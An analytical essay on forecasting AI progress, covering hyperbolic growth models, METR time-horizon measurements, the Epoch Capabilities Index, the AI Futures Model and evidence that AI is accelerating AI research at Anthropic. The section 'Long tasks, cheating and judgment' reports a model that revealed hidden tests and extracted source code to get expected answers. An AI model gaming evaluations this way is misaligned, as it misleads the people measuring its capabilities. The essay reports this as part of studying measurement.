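The most famous hyperbolic forecast concerns population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual explanation of S-curves in biology: animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their growth slows. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave this way. People can communicate and cooperate, however, so a larger population might get better at feeding and protecting itself and grow even faster. The three electrical engineers let the growth rate rise with the population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of the number of people in the world, from the time of Christ to 1958:

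N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026), with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The fit typically deviated from the population estimates by 7%.

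Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues used the date to argue for population control, which they thought would require cutting the birth rate by about half. They also knew the curve had limits. Extending it backwards puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

To support the date, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink largely because the date gets closer. They are about 24%, 26% and 14% of the time remaining.

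At first, the population grew faster than the formula predicted. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) puts it at 4 billion in 1975, when the formula gives 3.6 billion. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell behind around 1993. The growth rate had stopped following the hyperbola in the 1960s and 1970s, but because the population was already ahead, its total stayed close to the curve for another two decades. The forecast would have looked accurate to anyone who checked only the total.

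The US Census Bureau projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). The formula gives about 500 billion for that month, and its prediction passed 8.2 billion in 2004. The Bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

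The fit failed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues called for. This decline happened without the worldwide control mechanism they had in mind. Cooperation improved living conditions, as they had assumed, but better conditions did not keep raising the growth rate.

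Biological limits would have stopped the population from following the curve in any case. Two years before the date, the formula requires the population to grow by 50% a year. Even if nobody died, every woman and girl of any age would have to bear a child every year. This limit was obvious in 1960, though not from the formula's good fit to two thousand years of data.

### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's model

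World output has also grown faster and faster over the long run. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described this growth as a series of three exponential modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, instead of one hyperbola. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. If the pattern holds, a fourth mode could begin within a century, and the economy would then double in days or weeks. Hanson called the evidence for this weak, which is reasonable because three modes provide only two transitions to learn from.

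In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier hyperbolic models followed a single fixed path, but Roodman added random shocks at every step, so his model produces a probability distribution of dates when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that steady growth might be less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast, and pointed out that a model that included natural resources could produce a collapse instead. He also found that output had grown more slowly in recent decades than his model predicted. The model treats each period's shock as independent of the last, so it cannot easily represent a slowdown that lasts half a century. Von Foerster's curve stopped fitting the data because of the same kind of departure,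 and the slowdown is a good reason to distrust the 2047 date.

### Why hyperbolic dates fall between 2030 and 2050

Turchin counted the agreement of several such models on a date around 2030 as evidence. Much of that agreement follows from the equation, because any accelerating curve that roughly matches modern growth will reach infinity in the first two thirds of this century. World output was growing by 3% to 4% a year around 2000. With e between 0.5 and 1, the formula for the years to infinity gives 25 to 67 years, or dates from 2025 to 2067.

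Data from before 1900 changes the predicted date of infinite population surprisingly little. Thorstad gives the world's population as 1.6 billion in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975, a 2.5-fold rise. If e is 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so there was 2.5 times as much time left in 1900 as in 1975. The difference is 75 years, which leaves 50 years from 1975 and gives a date of 2025. This estimate uses only two data points but is within two years of the date that von Foerster and colleagues derived from 24.

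The models also share data. Estimates of world output before 1800 are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, so a hyperbola fitted to output partly repeats the one fitted to population. Other models are based on lists of historical milestones, and lists like those Kurzweil used may be biased towards recent events.

A forecaster can also choose where the series ends. Von Foerster's series ends in 1958, when growth was still accelerating, and Willms found that adding the data up to 2010 was enough to reject the model. Finally, nobody counts failed forecasts towards a consensus, so the remaining dates all lie in the future. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, give two examples of failed forecasts: the statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that the singularity would probably come in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky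 once forecast it for 2021.

### S-curves for data and for AI

Forecasters who expect growth to level off have to estimate a ceiling that the quantity has not yet reached. Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, wanted to counter what he considered apocalyptic talk of an information explosion. He used seven yearly figures for the digital data the world produces, from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 exabytes in 2012. The last two were projections when he wrote.

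An exponential curve growing 50% a year had a correlation of 0.9997 with these figures, and a logistic curve had a correlation of 0.9999. The difference is too small to favour either curve. As a second test, Makarenko extended both curves back to the year in which the world would have produced a single bit. The exponential gave 1885 and the logistic 1898. The exponential did better, because its date was closer to 1883, the average date of early digital inventions such as the telegraph.

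He chose a logistic curve because data needs a physical carrier, and exponential growth would produce more bits than there are particles in the universe by 2342. This proves growth must slow at some point in the next three centuries, but his fitted curve slows much sooner. On that curve, data production grows fastest in 2015, reaches 90% of its ceiling by 2020 and levels off at 13.2 zettabytes a year, so there is no explosion around 2030.

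This forecast has already failed. IDC estimates about 218 zettabytes for 2025, 17 times the ceiling. The rejected exponential gives 480 zettabytes, 2.2 times IDC's estimate. IDC may count data differently from Makarenko's sources, but that is unlikely to explain a 17-fold gap.

Makarenko assumed that people are the main source and consumers of data, and expected production to peak at 380 kilobits a second per person in 2023. Based on IDC's figure, it was about 6,700 in 2025. But he was right that growth would slow. It averaged 41% a year from 2012 to 2025, and IDC expects about 25% a year until 2029. An S-curve may still describe the growth of the world's data, but nobody could have estimated its ceiling from Makarenko's data, which ended at a fifth of the ceiling he chose.

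Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of singularity forecasts, applied the logistic curve to history as a whole. According to Jin and colleagues, he fitted it to 28 historical milestones and estimated when future ones would occur. Like Kurzweil's, his result depends on which events count as milestones, so it is weak evidence.

Jin and colleagues model the growth of AI as a sum of S-shaped logistic curves, one for each wave of research, so that a new wave can begin as the last one levels off. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and they cross-check the result against the number of AI papers on a large preprint server. By both measures, the current wave, which began with deep learning, grows fastest around 2024. Jin and colleagues expect this wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that the singularity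 is not coming in the foreseeable future.

The sum of logistics, which eventually levels off, explains 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems, compared with 94.5% for an exponential. But the log-periodic power law, which accelerates towards a singularity at a finite date, fits the same data about equally well. Physicists developed it to describe speculative bubbles. It explains 99.95% of the variation, and on a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it gets 168.9 and the sum of logistics 168.6.

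The fitted ceilings are also inconsistent. Jin and colleagues fit separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. For 2023, those three curves add up to about 770 systems, which matches the curve for all systems. In the long run, they add up to about 1,260, while the overall curve levels off at about 1,740. The data stop just before the supposed midpoint, so the ceiling is mostly guesswork.

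A more basic weakness is that the number of notable systems does not measure what they can do. A game-playing program from the 1950s counts as much as GPT-4. If companies released fewer but far more capable models, the count would level off while AI improved faster than ever.

The forecast can soon be tested against new data. The fitted curve adds about 96 notable systems a year at its peak in 2024 and about 65 a year by 2030. The curve for papers on language has its midpoint in early 2022, so the yearly number of these papers should have been falling since before ChatGPT came out that November. This is hard to believe, and it conflicts with the rapid expansion in language models that Jin and colleagues describe.

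### Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad argues against acceleration without relying on a fitted curve. He disputes the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so his argument is about superintelligence and has little bearing on when human-level AI will arrive.

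Supporters of the hypothesis often assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims so unlikely at the outset that only very strong evidence could support them, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Bloom and colleagues found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because the industry spent far more on it.
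- **A single bottleneck can hold up the rest.** As in the example of the ten-step research project, speeding up nine tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. AI could design chips quickly and still have to wait for mines, factories and power stations.
- **Physical limits close in.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips overheat.
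- **More computing power brings modest gains.** Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in each. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also examines the arguments for acceleration. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Bostrom derives hyperbolic growth by assuming that improvement becomes easier as a system becomes more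 intelligent. He bases this on Moore's law, which he takes to have held steady under roughly constant effort, but the effort was far from constant.

These are good objections to the arguments as Chalmers and Bostrom made them. The best reply on harder ideas is that diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out acceleration, because AI could also increase the research effort. A simple equation contains both effects:

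growth rate of x = c × E / x^b

Here x is the technology's performance, E is research effort, c is a constant and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research and their effort rises in proportion to x^s, the growth rate is proportional to x^(s − b), so s − b corresponds to e in the hyperbolic equation. Growth is faster than exponential if s is larger than b, exponential if they are equal and slower than exponential if s is smaller.

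The chip figures put b at about 0.19. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors by about 3 million, and keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort. This makes b equal to ln 18 / ln 3,000,000, so each doubling required only 14% more research effort than the last. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, growth would have been strongly hyperbolic. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman and Davidson include diminishing research productivity in their models, and growth in those models still accelerates.

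The disagreement is then about the value of s, and Thorstad's most important point here is the one about modest gains. If exponential growth in hardware brings only linear growth in useful research, s is close to zero and growth slows. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited supporters of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon, published in 2025, is such a measure. It does not determine s, since a model that completes tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much research.

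There are partial replies to his other points. Even a tenfold speed-up, though far from infinite, would fit ten years of research into one. Physical limits mean that growth must eventually stop, but not that it must stop before superintelligence, and the human brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require much power. Thorstad's case is therefore strong against the claim that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against the claim that it will accelerate for a few years. That might be long enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, because a superintelligence need not be a thousand times more intelligent than people.

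### Evidence that can decide the shape

Plotting the growth rate against the size of the quantity helps somewhat in such disputes. Fitting more curves to the same totals will not settle them. On this plot, the points form a flat line if growth is exponential, a rising line if it is hyperbolic, and a line that falls to zero at the ceiling if it is logistic. The break in population growth would have shown up this way about twenty years before the total fell below von Foerster's curve. The method still needs accurate data, and a temporary slowdown can look like an approaching ceiling.

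Evidence about the causes of growth is more useful than past totals. Birth rates were a better guide to the future population than two thousand years of population totals, because they determine the number of future parents. Forecasters of training compute can similarly study the supply of chips, power and money without fitting a curve.

Forecasting acceleration through AI research requires estimates of s and b. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI can help to estimate s, as can direct measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development. Estimating b requires records of how much effort each improvement took, including the computing power used in failed experiments. Either number may change over time. AI might greatly increase research effort while it automates the easy tasks, then add little until it can do the remaining ones, so growth could look hyperbolic for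 several years before it slowed.

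## Extrapolating measured capability and AI's effect on AI research

Since 2025, forecasters have had several years of comparable measurements of what AI systems can do, so they can extrapolate from these directly instead of inferring ability from data or compute. In 2026, they also gained evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears on whether progress will become faster than exponential.

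### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary tests are a poor basis for long trends. Models soon get almost every question right, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing skilled people on them. Its 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. The first had 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, and the third covered much of the range between.

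Each model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a k of about 0.58, which we can use in the curve to calculate the horizon for any other success rate.

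| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes (from the curve) |
| 99% | 7 seconds (from the curve) |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic, since METR did not measure them separately. Still, the 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. A forecaster who requires an 80% success rate therefore gets a date at least a year later than one who accepts 50%.

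People often misread a five-hour horizon to mean that a model works for five hours, or that it can replace an employee for that long.

### When models would complete month-long tasks

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, AI time horizons in recent years doubled faster than every seven months, the rate METR found in its original study.

| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
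|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original study | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, so it is the least certain. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to October 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 40%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

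Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, the month of work that Kwa and colleagues chose as their threshold, takes 3.4 doublings.

| Starting point | Success rate | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour, February 2025 | 50% | June 2029 | August 2027 |
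| Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours, March 2026 | 50% | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 1.5 hours, March 2026 | 80% | March 2030 | June 2028 |

The last row assumes that Mythos Preview has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as Opus 4.5. This row is probably the most relevant to employers. METR's Megan Kinniment said such tasks would have to be done more reliably to be useful in business, according to Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025).

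Because METR's original tasks are software tasks, none of these is a date for human-level AI.

### Long tasks, cheating and judgment

METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, but METR has few long tasks. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Since May 2026, METR has treated any measurement above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 as unreliable, and it could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. The series therefore became less informative at the time when forecasters most wanted to know whether progress was accelerating.

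Cheating also makes a model's capability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes overstates what the model can do without cheating, and counting them as failures may understate it.

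METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Exponential growth continued on tasks a program can check, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

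### Horizons on real research work

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting a logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's recent rates, but the October horizon was at most a seventh of METR's figure for Mythos Preview. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach month-long tasks in May 2029, two years later than in the fast extrapolation from METR's data.

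Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this gap invalidates forecasts based on METR's chart. By his estimate, the chart implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. The logistic curves above also show slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising only from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, although that is a long extrapolation from two points. Agents got better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

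Naam is right that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks, but part of the gap probably comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long its own work would take. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular developers to fix the same problems. That difference alone could explain a sevenfold gap but not a 33-fold one, and it would not change the growth rate.

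Success rates varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they gave agents harder work in October than in March, the success rates understate the progress.

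### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability and that each test has a difficulty and a steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. It estimates these values together from published results. The index can compare two models that were never run on the same test by using other models that were run on both of their tests. It can therefore continue after individual tests become too easy.

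Points on the index have no natural unit. An exponential rise in the time horizon roughly corresponds to a straight line on the index, so a forecaster looks for a change in points gained per year. A single score is also imprecise. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range covers six months of progress.

According to Epoch AI, the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

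The newest scores show little further acceleration among public models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch's trend since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own models on an internal version of the index and reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's trend.

Nobody knows which score would amount to human-level AI, so the index alone cannot give a date for it. It is more useful for checking whether progress has sped up.

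### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. AI 2027 describes one course of events in detail, whereas the Project's later AI Futures Model produces a probability distribution over dates.

The model simulates the progress of the leading AI company. Effective compute rises as training compute grows at a projected rate and researchers find better methods. As it rises, AI takes over more of the coding, so researchers can run their experiments sooner. The company has an automated coder once effective compute reaches a threshold, which the forecaster has to estimate from other evidence.

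Automated coding speeds up only part of AI research, because experiments still need computing power and somebody has to decide which ones to run. The model represents skill at choosing experiments as research taste. A company whose AI has better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. Once its AI has enough taste, the company reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone, an AI so good that the company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. The next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it at least as demanding a milestone as human-level AI.

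The model includes the same feedback from automation as Davidson's 2023 model, but it bases its thresholds on the performance of current systems instead of the brain. In August 2026, the Project added a delay by requiring a company to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better methods, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### The forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

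| Median date for an automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because the horizon was growing faster than they had thought. METR had released its revised series, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one year,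 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower threshold. Growing from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes to three working years takes 13.7 doublings, or 75 months at the old rate and 55 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one working year shortens this by only six more months. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach that threshold at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median is earlier because his model allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially and includes help from AI.

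Both adjustments are hard to justify from data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift because its threshold is less uncertain.

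A simple version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. The current uplift and its doubling time can both change the date a good deal:

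| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. A METR experiment found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR warned in February 2026 that this was probably too low, since many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In an Anthropic staff survey that April, the average estimate was 4-fold, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier. In a wider survey that METR published in May, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. The gain therefore rose from 30% to 100%, doubling about every seven months. Respondents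 expected much slower growth over the following year, to only 2.5-fold by March 2027.

Records of code don't rely on people's judgments of their own productivity, but they can overstate gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic thinks almost certainly overstates the real gain. In July, METR calculated that if the code were as good as before and researchers had spent half their time coding, one standard economic model would give a research uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8.

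The authors were somewhat encouraged that the August update changed the dates less than the April one did, and that all three methods gave similar answers. They also said the dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate pause would make the dates later.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of compute and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic could redact anything confidential from the public version of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

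METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length:

- **Test scores.** On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
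- **Training compute.** METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.
- **Staff reports.** Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, mostly by assisting researchers instead of working alone.
- **Bottlenecks.** METR found no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times, so it was not confident in this.

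The test scores are the best public evidence, but they depend heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. METR counted three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could have been a single jump with no change in the underlying rate.

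The staff reports are weaker evidence. People using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what others had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR drew on informal polls for this figure, although in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey with a small sample and questionable framing.

METR also said that its central estimate of the acceleration could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index misses part of AI's practical effect. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, if other causes contributed more than METR thought, or if gains on checkable tasks do not extend to other work.

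Even so, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment on the redacted evidence.

### From a twofold pace to a forecast for 2027

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined this guess with the doubled pace and estimated that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their figure is consistent with taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

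Accelerating overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. Part of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which AI has not accelerated, so the whole acceleration has to come from better methods. Suppose compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold a year, as in Epoch's data. For effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast on that scale, or about 16-fold a year.

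That requires a large increase in research effort. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a formula for how the pace of software progress depends on effort:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI, and research compute is the compute available for experiments. The table applies the formula to METR's range.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Increase in labour if research compute stays on trend | Increase in labour if research compute rises equally |
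|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 times | 5.3 times | 21-fold | 5.3-fold |

On these assumptions, the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would speed up overall progress 2.3 times. The self-reports are therefore somewhat high compared with METR's central estimate but within its range. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, ten times what its staff were then reporting. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this, arguing that a 40-fold acceleration of labour would much more than double the pace. The formula gives a speed-up of about fourfold, which supports Redwood's argument.

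The AI Futures Project had not expected this pace so soon. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The new estimate was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

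| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

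The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from keeping only the model runs that matched an observation, and the model had given that observation a chance of less than 4%. Keeping matching runs is a standard way to update a forecast, but when an observation is that unlikely, the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs are then a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions. They found that the date became later when they also required runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

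The other methods do not depend on the full model, but they share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates, so an error in those sources would shift more than one date. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. The forecast again depends on the shape of the curve, since starting from 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in February 2028, while a logistic curve passes 90% in early 2027.

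### Doubts about the acceleration and its cause

Anthropic's public estimates were lower than METR's. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Mowshowitz, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5-fold or more. These statements are all compatible with METR's range. They don't contradict an acceleration, but they are a reason to be less confident that it is exactly twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

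After METR published its findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a separate Anthropic analysis in the following weeks.

OpenAI's figures are a better reason for doubt. If AI were transforming research everywhere, OpenAI's internal index should also be rising about twice as fast as before, but it is only 17% above Epoch's trend. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research. The difference also fits METR's worry that Anthropic started from an unusually low rate and that some of its acceleration was catching up. Benjamin Todd raised a similar possibility about Anthropic's revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he wrote that growth might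 slow now that the company had caught up with OpenAI. He also suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos. METR's later finding on compute weakens that explanation for the acceleration as a whole.

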